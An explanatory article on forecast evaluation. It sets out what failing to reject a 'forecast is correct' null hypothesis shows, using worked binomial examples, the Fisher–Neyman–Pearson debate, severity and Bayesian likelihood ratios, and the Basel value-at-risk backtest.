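# Null hypotheses in forecast evaluation: does failing to reject a model show that it is right?

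## What is tested when a forecast is checked against what happened?

Evaluating a forecast means judging it, or the model that produced it, by comparing the forecast with what later happened. Meteorologists have done this for more than a century, and banking supervisors, ecologists, climate scientists and election forecasters do it in their own ways. One common procedure comes from statistical hypothesis testing. The evaluator supposes that the forecast is right, works out which observations would then be surprising, and checks whether any of them occurred. If any did, the evaluator rejects the forecast. Otherwise the forecast passes, and evaluators often describe it as "consistent with the observations".

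### Forecasts and calibration

A forecast is a statement about an event or quantity that nobody has yet observed. It may be a single figure, such as 12 millimetres of rain tomorrow. A probability forecast instead assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, such as 70% to rain and 30% to no rain.

One probability forecast is close to uncheckable on its own. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote the explanation that the UK Met Office used to give the public. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, because 80% is not certainty. But over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, it should have rained on about 80% of them. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match the frequencies in this way is calibrated (meteorologists prefer the word "reliable"). Chatterjee and Barber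 (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a medical case: among all the patients to whom a diagnostic system assigns a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% should have it. Write f for the stated probability, and Y = 1 if the event happens. Calibration then requires

P(Y = 1 | f = s) = s, for every probability s that the forecaster uses.

Calibration is less than most people mean by a good forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but does not distinguish one day from another. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, prove more generally that a forecaster is calibrated whether they use all, some or none of the available information, as long as the stated probability is the true one given the information used.

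Even a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will not exactly match the observed frequencies in a finite record. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 days the stated probability lay between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. If the chance of rain was 45% each day, and the days were independent, it would rain on 8 or more of the 15 days about 35% of the time. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the forecaster underestimated the chance of rain. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes measures of calibration, which give the size of the error, from hypothesis tests, which address whether chance could account for it.

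### The parts of a test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the tester keeps unless the data are strong evidence against it. Here, "correctness null" is short for the null hypothesis that the forecast is right or, in a calibration test, that the forecast is calibrated. An alternative is a way the world might be if the null hypothesis is false.

The tester then picks a test statistic, a number that grows as the data move away from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold, including that nobody chose which analysis to present after seeing the results. Traditional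 definitions leave this condition out. Since the p-value is calculated by assuming that the forecast is correct, it cannot also be the probability that the forecast is correct.

The tester fixes a significance level, often 5%, before seeing the data, then rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. The tester may reject a forecast that is right (a type I error) or pass one that is wrong (a type II error). The significance level caps how often a type I error happens. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, and so avoiding a type II error, when a stated alternative is true. It differs from one alternative to the next.

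### Twenty forecasts of 70%

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 70% chance. If the forecaster is right, 14 of them should happen on average. The test statistic is the difference between 14 and the number of events that happen, ignoring sign. The tester rejects the forecast if this difference is 5 or more, which means that either 9 or fewer events happen or 19 or more do.

Under the correctness null the count follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k events is

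P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(20−k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 20. For k = 9 that is 167,960 × 0.04035 × 0.00000177, or 1.2%. Counts of 8 and below add another 0.5%, so the lower end of the rejection rule has a probability of about 1.7%. At the upper end, 19 events have a probability of 0.68% and 20 events 0.08%, which makes about 0.8%. In total the test rejects a correct forecaster about 2.5% of the time. A tester who tolerates 5% might like a stricter rule, but counts come in whole numbers: rejecting at a distance of 4 would turn away a correct forecaster 8.3% of the time.

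The power calculation uses the same rejection rule but puts the true chance in the formula. If the true chance is 50%, for instance, 0.5 replaces both 0.7 and 0.3.

| True chance of each event | 9 or fewer happen | 19 or more happen | Test rejects | Forecast passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (forecast right) | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 60% | 12.8% | 0.05% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 0.002% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
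| 90% | under 0.001% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 60.8% |

A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 70% chance of landing heads passes the test more often than not. If the true chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 70% passes seven times out of eight.

A test's power depends on which alternative is true, so testers need a convention for which value to report. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) requires the tester to name the smallest discrepancy worth detecting, then report the lowest power over all alternatives at least that far from the forecast. Suppose the smallest error that matters here is 20 percentage points, and all the events have the same true chance. The alternatives are then chances of 50% or lower and 90% or higher, and the lowest power among them is 39%, at 90%.

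Twenty events is a short record, but a test can miss a small error even in a long one. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports simulations of a calibration test at the 5% level, using 1,000 simulated samples. The test reliably detected a large miscalibration in samples of more than 10,000 cases, but it missed a small one about 40% of the time even with 50,000 cases.

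### Four claims that sound alike

Say that 11 of the 20 events happen. The count is 3 below the expected 14, the p-value is 22%, and the forecast passes the test. Someone summarising the result might write that the test did not reject the forecast, that the forecast is right, that it is accurate enough, or that it beats the competition. Each of these claims needs its own null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis it calls for | What a rejection would show |
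|---|---|---|
| The test did not reject the forecast | The forecast is right | The forecast is wrong |
| The forecast is right | The forecast is wrong, by however little | The forecast is exactly right (no usable test exists) |
| The forecast is accurate enough for a purpose | The forecast is wrong by at least a stated margin | The error is smaller than the margin |
| The forecast is better than another | The other forecast scores at least as well on average | The forecast scores better, though it may still be wrong |

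Only the first claim follows from the 11 events. The margin in the third row is the largest error the user of the forecast could accept, and the scores in the fourth row measure forecast error.

With enough cases, a calibration test can reject a model whose error is too small to matter. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, examined a model that predicts whether a baby will have a low birth weight. The classical calibration test, which sorts predictions into bins and compares expected with observed counts, clearly rejected the model. They also computed their own confidence band, a range that contains the whole curve of true probabilities with a stated confidence. The band was compatible with perfect calibration throughout, and for the small probabilities that matter most in this application, it was narrow enough to show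 that any error was slight. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers rejection inevitable in a big enough sample, since no real data set matches a theoretical distribution perfectly.

A rejected forecast can also be the best one available. Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and tested its calibration as training went on. The calibration test fairly consistently rejected the versions with the best predictive scores. Two forecasts can also both look calibrated when one is more useful than the other. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, compared forecasts of butterfly numbers from a bare baseline model and from a regression. Both looked calibrated, but the regression was considerably better at telling large populations from small ones.

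### Why the tester starts from "the forecast is right"

Testers make a forecast's correctness the null hypothesis for a largely mathematical reason, even though a test can then only count against the forecast and users mostly want to hear that it is good. To compute a p-value, the tester needs to know how often each possible result would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If the null hypothesis is "each event has a 70% chance, independently of the others", the binomial formula gives those frequencies. "The forecast is wrong" is too vague for this calculation, because the true chance could be 5%, 50% or 69.9%, or even different for each of 20 events. Calibration tests still commonly use "the forecast is not calibrated" as the alternative hypothesis, as *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) does.

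Swapping the two hypotheses does not solve the problem. Suppose the null hypothesis is "the true chance is anything but 70%", and the tester tolerates a 5% error rate. The test must then reject at most 5% of the time when the true chance is 69%, 69.9%, 69.99% and so on. The probability of rejection varies smoothly with the true chance, so it cannot exceed 5% at exactly 70% either. A forecaster who was exactly right would therefore pass the test at most 5% of the time, however many events were recorded. This is why the second row of the table has no usable test and the third row needs a margin.

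Calibration error is also hard to measure when a forecaster never states the same probability twice, because each stated probability then has only one outcome, which is almost no evidence about a frequency. Chatterjee and Barber make this precise for forecasts that can take any value in some interval around a probability c. Whatever formula the evaluator uses to estimate the average squared calibration error, its expected value is off by about c(1 − c)/2 or more in some possible worlds. For c near 50% that is 0.125, the square of a 35-point gap, and collecting more data does not shrink it. Evaluators avoid this problem by assuming that the true frequencies do not change sharply between neighbouring probabilities. They don't need that assumption to test the correctness null, which already takes the calibration error to be zero, and Chatterjee and Barber derive a test of it that keeps to its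 significance level in finite samples.

The null hypothesis that a forecast is correct can also imply facts about the data that the tester would otherwise have to guess. In weather records, for example, one day's outcome depends on the day before. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, strengthens the null hypothesis to require that each stated probability be the true one given all earlier forecasts and outcomes. If each forecast looks only one step ahead, this implies what the tester needs to know about the dependence between days. However, the test has demonstrated power only against a narrower class of faults, those in which the frequencies don't match the stated probabilities. It could therefore miss a forecaster who violates the strengthened hypothesis by ignoring yesterday's weather.

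### The standard resampling test

A real forecaster uses many different probabilities, so a single binomial distribution will not do. The usual answer is to simulate. In the version that Silva Filho and colleagues set out, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a measure of calibration error. A common one sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.
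2. Compute it for the real forecasts and the real outcomes.
3. Keep the forecasts and make up new outcomes, drawing each event with exactly the probability that the forecaster stated.
4. Compute the same measure for the made-up outcomes, and repeat the draw many times, perhaps 1,000.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated records with a larger error than the real one, and reject the correctness null if that share is below the significance level.

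In the paper's worked example, the real error was 0.1787. Only about 1.6% of the simulated records had a larger error, so the paper rejected the null hypothesis of calibration at the 5% level. If the share had been above 5%, the procedure would have ended with "accept the null hypothesis", which the paper immediately explains as a lack of sufficient evidence that the forecasts are uncalibrated.

The method goes back to *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), which used it to draw bars on a graph showing how far a reliable forecaster's frequencies would stray by chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues turned it into a test for machine-learning classifiers. Their version also resamples the forecasts before drawing the outcomes, a step that Silva Filho and colleagues leave out. The third step relies on the null hypothesis that the forecasts are correct, because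 it uses them to generate the simulated data. The hypothesis that the forecasts are wrong doesn't specify how to generate data.

A test's actual error rate can differ from its stated one. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) cites experiments with ten outcome classes in which the resampling test produced p-values that were too small, and so rejected calibrated models too often. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) warn that their resampling bands assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases, which forecasters may not have in practice.

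Even when all the assumptions hold, readers tend to read too much into a pass. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* gathers surveys of journals in psychology, neuropsychology and conservation biology. In 38% to 63% of the sampled articles, researchers treated a failure to reject "there is no effect" as showing that there was none. Concluding that a forecast is right because a test did not reject it is the same mistake. In the 20-event test, a correct forecaster passes 97.5% of the time, and one who says 70% about coin tosses passes 59% of the time. Learning only that the forecaster passed should therefore multiply the odds that the true chance was 70% rather than 50% by about 1.65.

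## Is a passed test evidence that the forecast is right?

Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether passing a test is evidence for the null hypothesis, usually without forecasts in mind. In most of their examples, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect (for example, that a treatment does nothing), and the researcher hopes to reject it. When the null hypothesis is that a forecast is correct, the forecaster hopes the test will not reject it, so the dispute is about the result the forecaster wants to report.

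### A null hypothesis is never proved

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who introduced the term "null hypothesis", denied that a pass proves anything. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of a 1935 chapter, describes an experiment on a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. She tastes eight cups, four of each kind, and sorts them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

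Suppose she correctly identifies three of the four cups of each kind. Someone guessing would do at least that well 24% of the time (17 in 70), so the result is not significant and the null hypothesis that she can't taste the difference passes. But a woman who can taste the difference most of the time would often get three right as well. Fisher concluded that a null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". Likewise, one mistake would disprove a claim that she has perfect skill, but no finite number of correct answers would prove it.

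Fisher's remedy for a weak experiment was to make it larger. With twelve cups, a guesser makes at most one mistake of each kind in 37 trials out of 924, or 4%, so the woman could make such a mistake and still produce a significant result. Fisher called the larger experiment more sensitive because it can detect a smaller degree of skill. Yet he refused to put a number on the risk of accepting a false null hypothesis. He argued that the only probabilities available in a test of significance are those that follow from the null hypothesis. An evaluator who agrees can't say that a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads would pass the 20-event test 59% of the time, because that figure depends on the alternative hypothesis that the coin is fair.

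In *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Johnny van Doorn object that Fisher's view leaves no way to measure the evidence for a scientific law. They quote Harold Jeffreys, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, who complained that Fisher's procedure treats the law as something "set up like a coconut to stand until it is hit". When the null hypothesis is that a forecast is correct, the forecast likewise stands until a test rejects it. Fisher's account gives no measure of how much better the forecast looks after surviving a thousand checks than after surviving one.

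*Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints an exchange that began in *Nature* in 1935 with a letter from Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a fisheries naturalist who had studied under Fisher. He complained that many British researchers used the same test both to refute a hypothesis and to establish its opposite. They might test whether a sample came from a normal distribution (the bell curve), find that the test just failed to reject this at the 5% level, and treat the sample as normal. But infinitely many other distributions would have fitted the sample at least as well. Buchanan-Wollaston wrote that researchers had to reserve judgement in the large region between clear rejection and clear support.

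Karl Pearson, who had invented the test, replied that he had never used it to decide whether a hypothesis was true. For him a good fit meant that a curve described the data well enough to be useful, and anyone was free to find a better one. He said he had "never found a normal curve fit anything if there are enough observations". He also warned that telling a normal curve from a flat rectangle takes a sample of more than 100. On this reading, a pass is evidence about whether a model is accurate enough for a purpose, but Pearson didn't say how large an error would be too large.

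### "Accept" as a rule of action

Karl Pearson's son Egon and the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman reintroduced alternative hypotheses. Neyman and Pearson (1928) argued that a tester who won't consider any alternative has no problem to solve. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. A test could instead serve as a rule of behaviour, in which the tester computes a number from the data, rejects the hypothesis if the number exceeds a limit, and accepts it otherwise. The rule doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true in the case at hand, but people who follow it will not be wrong too often in the long run.

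To "accept" a forecast in this sense is to act as if it were right. A company that hires forecasters with the 20-event test will turn away about 25 of every 1,000 who are right to say 70%, and hire about 588 of every 1,000 who say 70% about fair coins. Whether that is a good policy depends on how much harm each mistake does. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to an old problem about courts, where a rule that convicts fewer innocent people also acquits more guilty ones. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

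Fisher thought that treating tests as an "acceptance procedure" was a travesty of science. In 1955 he blamed the idea on mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences, according to the summary that the blog post *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reproduces. Neyman (1956) replied in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* that "no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible" without alternative hypotheses and the probabilities of both kinds of error.

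Neyman did sometimes go beyond long-run rules. In *Neyman, Power, and Severity*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014) quotes a 1955 paper in which he discussed an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A test on a small number of observations had failed to reject a hypothesis. Neyman called it "dangerous" to treat this result as confirmation, because the test had only a slim chance of detecting an error even if there was one. He added that the situation would have been "radically different" if the power had been greater than 0.95. Here Neyman was judging what one particular pass is worth as evidence, which the theory of 1933 did not do. The 20-event test falls well short of his standard, since its power against a true chance of 50% is 41%.

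### Surviving a severe test

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar requirement through different reasoning. He held that evidence can refute a theory but cannot make it probable. Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, describes how Popper rejected both logics of confirmation, such as Carnap's, and the use of probability to measure support. He called a theory corroborated if it had survived a serious attempt to refute it, meaning a test that the theory would probably have failed if it were false. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noted that more precise measurements make the test harder for a theory that predicts a number.

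Corroboration is of limited use to anyone who has to rely on a forecast. Mayo and Cox (2006) explain in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* that Popper regarded it as at most a report on past performance, with no implication that the theory would be reliable in future. But people usually look up a forecaster's record to decide whether to believe the next forecast.

Mayo keeps Popper's demand for severity but thinks that passing a severe test does justify a conclusion. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, supposing the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well. The claim doesn't have to be the null hypothesis, and it usually shouldn't be when the test has failed to reject the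 null. The claim that the true chance is above 50% can pass severely, but the claim that it is exactly 70% cannot, because a true chance of 69.9% would produce almost the same results.

Mayo and Spanos consider a test of the null hypothesis that the average of some quantity is at most 12. The tester takes 100 measurements, whose mean has a standard error of 0.2, and rejects the hypothesis if the mean exceeds 12.4. The mean is 12.3, so the hypothesis passes. Suppose someone concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. If it were 12.1, the measured mean would exceed 12.3 with a probability of only 0.16, which is the severity of the claim. The severity is 0.95 for the claim that the average is at most 12.63, and 0.9997 for the claim that it is at most 13. The pass is therefore strong evidence that the average is not far above 12, but it doesn't rule out a small excess.

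The same calculation works for the 20 forecasts of 70%. If 14 of the events happen, the severity of the claim "the true chance is above 50%" is the probability that a 50% chance would have produced 13 or fewer, which is 94%. For "above 60%" it is 75%. If only 10 events happen, the forecast still passes, but the severities fall to 41% and 13%. To the nearest percentage point, these equal the test's power against 50% and 60%, because 10 is the lowest count that passes. Power measures severity for a forecast that barely passes, and Mayo and Spanos criticise Neyman's use of power because every pass is then assessed as if it were that narrow.

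A test's severity also depends on which faults it can detect. Mayo and Cox distinguish focused tests, which look for one kind of inadequacy in a model, from omnibus tests, which look for any kind. A forecaster who passes a test aimed at overconfidence has given some evidence of not being overconfident. Passing an omnibus test usually gives weaker evidence of this, because omnibus tests tend to be insensitive, often extremely so, to any specific fault. At the extreme, no possible outcome would lead the tester to reject the forecast. In another chapter, *More Auditing* (2018), Mayo calls passing such a test "BENT", for "bad evidence, no test".

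### What a pass does to the odds

Bayesians treat a pass like any other observation. It supports the forecast over a rival to the degree that it was more probable under the forecast than under the rival. Write "right" for the hypothesis that the forecast is right and "rival" for one definite alternative. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(right | pass) / P(rival | pass) = [P(right) / P(rival)] × [P(pass | right) / P(pass | rival)].

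The fraction on the left is the odds on the forecast after the pass, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the pass changes the odds. The theory of testing already has names for both of its parts. The forecast passes with probability 1 minus the significance level if it is right, and with probability 1 minus the power if the rival is true. Therefore

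likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − significance level) / (1 − power).

The significance level in this formula must be the rate at which the test actually rejects correct forecasts. For the 20-event test, that rate is 2.5%, even if the tester was willing to accept 5%.

| Test | Passes if the forecast is right | Passes if the rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
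| 20 events, rival 60% | 97.5% | 87.2% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 events, rival 50% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 1.66 | 62% |
| 5% level, 80% power | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 5% level, 95% power | 95% | 5% | 19 | 95% |

To check the last column, suppose 500 forecasters say 70% about events that do have a 70% chance, and 500 others say 70% about fair coin flips. About 488 of the first group and 294 of the second pass the 20-event test, so 62% of those who pass are right, compared with 50% of all the forecasters. If the second group's events had a 60% chance instead, only 53% of those who pass would be right.

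The tester needs about 75 events to reach 95% power against a true chance of 50% at a significance level of about 5%, and about 290 events against a true chance of 60%. How much confidence a pass justifies also depends on the starting odds. An evaluator who initially gives the forecast a 10% chance of being right, and the rival 90%, would raise the forecast's chance to 68% after a pass in the 95%-power test, but only to about 16% after a pass in the 20-event test against a rival of 50%.

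In the 20-event test, counts outside the passing range come up 41.2% of the time if the true chance is 50% and 2.5% of the time if it is 70%. A rejection therefore favours the rival by a likelihood ratio of nearly 17, ten times the ratio by which a pass favours the forecast. Fisher's asymmetry between disproving and proving still holds in Bayesian terms, but it is a matter of degree and depends on the design of the test. With a 5% level and 95% power there is no asymmetry, because a pass multiplies the odds on the forecast by 19 and a rejection divides them by 19. Neyman had reached the same conclusion without using prior probabilities. Mayo and Spanos quote his remark that a decision in favour of a hypothesis is justifiable in the same sense as a decision against it only if the power to detect an appreciable error is large, "say .95 or greater".

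### Twelve events out of twenty

A forecast passes the 20-event test with any count from 10 to 18. Anyone who knows the count should use it, because it can be evidence against the forecast even when the forecast passes.

Say that 12 of the 20 events happen. The forecast passes comfortably: the count is 2 below the expected 14, and a correct forecaster would do at least that badly 47% of the time. Now compare the probability of exactly 12 events under the forecast with its probability under a true chance of 50%. The number of ways to choose 12 events from 20 is the same in both and cancels out, which leaves

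(0.7/0.5)^12 × (0.3/0.5)^8 = 56.7 × 0.0168 ≈ 0.95.

Against a true chance of 60% the ratio is

(0.7/0.6)^12 × (0.3/0.4)^8 = 6.36 × 0.100 ≈ 0.64.

Both ratios are below 1, so the data slightly favour the rivals. If the forecast and its rival start out equally probable, the forecast's probability falls to 49% against the 50% rival and to 39% against the 60% rival. Someone who knew only that the forecast had passed would have raised its probability in both cases.

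| Events that happen | p-value | Likelihood ratio, 70% to 50% | Likelihood ratio, 70% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 47% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 100% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 47% | 28 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 8% | 154 | 9.0 |

The ratio of 1.66 for a bare pass is an average of figures like those in the third column, taken over all nine passing counts and weighted by how often each would occur if the true chance were 50%. Anyone who knows the count can use the ratio for that count instead. The p-value is no substitute for it, because the test statistic ignores the direction of the miss. Ten events favour the 50% rival almost six to one and 18 events favour the forecast 154 to one, although the p-value is 8% for both. But 18 events are also about ten times as probable under a true chance of 90% as under the forecast's 70%.

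Severity and the likelihood ratio measure different things, so they give different readings of the 12 events. The claim "the true chance is above 50%" passes with a moderately good severity of 75%. The likelihood ratio compares 50% with exactly 70%, and it is close to 1, at 0.95, because a record of 12 out of 20 lies midway between the two. Mayo and Spanos regard such comparisons between two single values as artificial and exclude them from their theory. Mayo and Cox accept the likelihood ratio as one way to choose between two definite hypotheses, but they think such cases are very rare.

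Bayesians object to severity because it ignores how common good forecasters are. Suppose that, of every 100 people who say 70%, 99 are talking about fair coins and one is a good forecaster. If one of the 100 sees 14 events out of 20 happen, the claim "The true chance is above 50%" has a severity of 94%. But the odds that this person is the good forecaster have risen only from 1:99 to about 5:99, a probability of roughly 5%. Mayo and Spanos would reply that severity was never meant to be the probability that a claim is true, and that Neyman and Pearson designed their tests to avoid relying on prior probabilities. That is a fair answer when nobody knows the mix of good and bad forecasters, but an evaluator who does know it would lose important information by leaving it out.

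### Absence of evidence

Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not prove it. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) makes this point about medicine, objecting to the term "negative" for clinical trials that find no significant difference between treatments. It cites a survey of 71 such trials, of which only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness.

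One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The result was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although the data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. The formula for a pass gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the slogan is exactly right in this case, because the result was no evidence against a difference of that size.

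The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general law. If a test's power exceeds its significance level, a pass is more likely when there is no effect than when there is one, so a failure to find something is usually at least weak evidence that it isn't there. With 90% power at the 5% level, a pass is 9.5 times as likely when there is no effect (a likelihood ratio of 9.5). Martin Burton, in a blog post for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, accepts that a large body of data with no detectable difference can justify saying that a treatment "does not work", meaning that any remaining effect is too small to matter. Altman and Bland's advice is compatible with this. They tell readers to ask first whether there are any data, and then to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval as well as the p-value.

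Several weak failures to reject can even conceal strong evidence of an effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials found a significant benefit, and doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment. Taken together, the trials showed that it cut deaths by 22%. If the drugs did nothing and the trials were independent, five or more of the 24 would reach significance at the 5% level only about 0.6% of the time. By the same calculation, a record of 19 passes in 24 tests counts heavily against a forecaster, even though most of the verdicts are favourable.

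In the early weeks of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, nobody knew whether it was less lethal than the variant before it. A study failed to reject the hypothesis that Omicron was no less lethal, and the *Financial Times* reported this as "no evidence" that it was. The blog post *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* compares the report with the forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The consensus probability that Omicron was less lethal dropped from 72% to 63% when the study came out, but soon recovered and rose to 80%.

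If the study was the only news behind the drop from 72% (odds of 2.57 to 1) to 63% (1.70 to 1), the forecasters treated its result as about 1.5 times as probable under the null hypothesis, that Omicron was no less lethal, as under the alternative. That likelihood ratio is correct for a failure to reject at the 5% level if the test's power was about 37%, and it is close to the 1.66 for a pass in the 20-event test. The Metaculus forecasters treated the study as weak evidence for the null hypothesis, while a newspaper reader might well have thought it settled the question.

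### When the rival is "anything else"

All the likelihood ratios so far compare the forecast with one specific alternative. "The forecast is wrong" is too vague to serve as one because, as a reader commented on the essay *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, "the negation of a model is not a model". The essay argues that nobody can judge a hypothesis in isolation. Evaluators need to compare it with the best alternatives they can think of, and they should not treat any hypothesis as the default.

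Jeffreys had proposed a way round this in 1939, quoted in *On Hypotheses (Null hypothesis)* (2021). The tester puts half of the prior probability on the exact value stated by the null hypothesis and spreads the other half over the other possible values. The alternative then has a definite prediction, which is the average of those other values' predictions, weighted by their prior probabilities. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative. It works like a likelihood ratio, and a value above 1 counts in favour of the null hypothesis.

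In the example with 12 events, an evaluator could spread the alternative evenly over every chance from 0% to 100%. Each count from 0 to 20 then has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. The forecast gives 12 events a probability of 11.4%, so the Bayes factor is 11.4 / 4.8, or about 2.4 in favour of the forecast. If the evaluator started at even odds, the probability that the forecast is right rises from 50% to 71%. An evaluator who thinks overconfidence is the only realistic worry might instead spread the alternative evenly between 50% and 70%. Under this alternative the probability of 12 events is 15.7%, the Bayes factor is 0.73, and the probability that the forecast is right falls from 50% to 42%.

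The two calculations reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The broad alternative does badly because much of its weight lies on chances such as 5% or 95%, which almost never produce 12 events out of 20. An evaluator can therefore make a forecast look good by comparing it with a vague enough alternative. A Bayes factor means little unless the evaluator reports the alternative and can defend it as a realistic description of how this forecaster might be wrong.

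Despite this weakness, Bayes factors can reflect the fact that a longer record of the same quality is better evidence for the forecast, as most people would expect. Fisher's procedure has no way to express this. The p-value is 100% if 14 events out of 20 happen, and it is still 100% if 140 out of 200 happen, while the Bayes factor for the forecast over the broad alternative rises from 4 to about 12.

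Bayesian comparisons are also limited, because they cover only the models the investigator has thought of. In *More Auditing*, Mayo recounts the statistician George Box's example of an investigator who compares three models and gets probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. A fourth model that the investigator never thought of could be a thousand times more probable than the third. Setting aside a little probability for "something else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say what "something else" predicts. Box therefore used Bayesian methods only to estimate quantities within a model. To check whether the data were compatible with the model at all, he used significance tests, which don't require an alternative model.

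The 20 forecasts can illustrate Box's point. Suppose that the first 14 events happen and the last 6 do not. The total equals the expected 14, so the forecast passes with a p-value of 100%, and the likelihood ratio favours 70% over 50% by five to one. But if every event had the same chance and the events were independent, all 38,760 possible orders of 14 events and 6 non-events would be equally probable, and this is one of only two in which all the events fall together at one end. Something evidently changed after the fourteenth event. The test and the comparison of 70% with 50% could not detect the change because both used only the total.

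## How do wrong forecasts pass?

A wrong forecast can pass a test because the record is too short to reveal the error, or because the test does not measure that kind of error. A longer record helps only in the first case. Banking supervision has examples of both, and the supervisors have published the error rates of their own test.

### Counting a bank's bad days

Many banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies use a model to state a daily "value at risk", an amount that the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors use these figures to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses, so a bank saves money by stating low figures. As a check, supervisors count how many of the last 250 trading days (about a year) were "exceptions", days when the loss exceeded the stated figure.

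The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, introduced this backtest in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, which means it passes without a penalty and does not have to show anything further. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where it must normally hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the increase in capital is meant to be automatic.

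If the model is right and the days are independent, the binomial formula used for the 20 forecasts of 70% also applies here, with 250 days and a 1% chance of an exception each day. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. Replacing the 1% with a higher rate gives the probability that a wrong model passes.

| True exception rate | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Bank stays green | Likelihood ratio of a green result, right model to this one | Stated loss is too low by |
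|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (model right) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 1 | 0% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 2.0 | 12% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 7.0 | 19% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 33 | 25% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 195 | 29% |

The last column assumes that daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Real losses often have fatter tails, in which case the stated figure could be further off. Even under the normal assumption, a bank that understates its risk by 12% has a 44% chance of passing.

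The third column agrees with the error tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the rules. The guidance states, in a sentence carried over from 1996, that accepting green results carries "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". That is fair if an inaccurate model has a true rate of 4% or 5%, but it is hard to reconcile with the figure of 43.9%.

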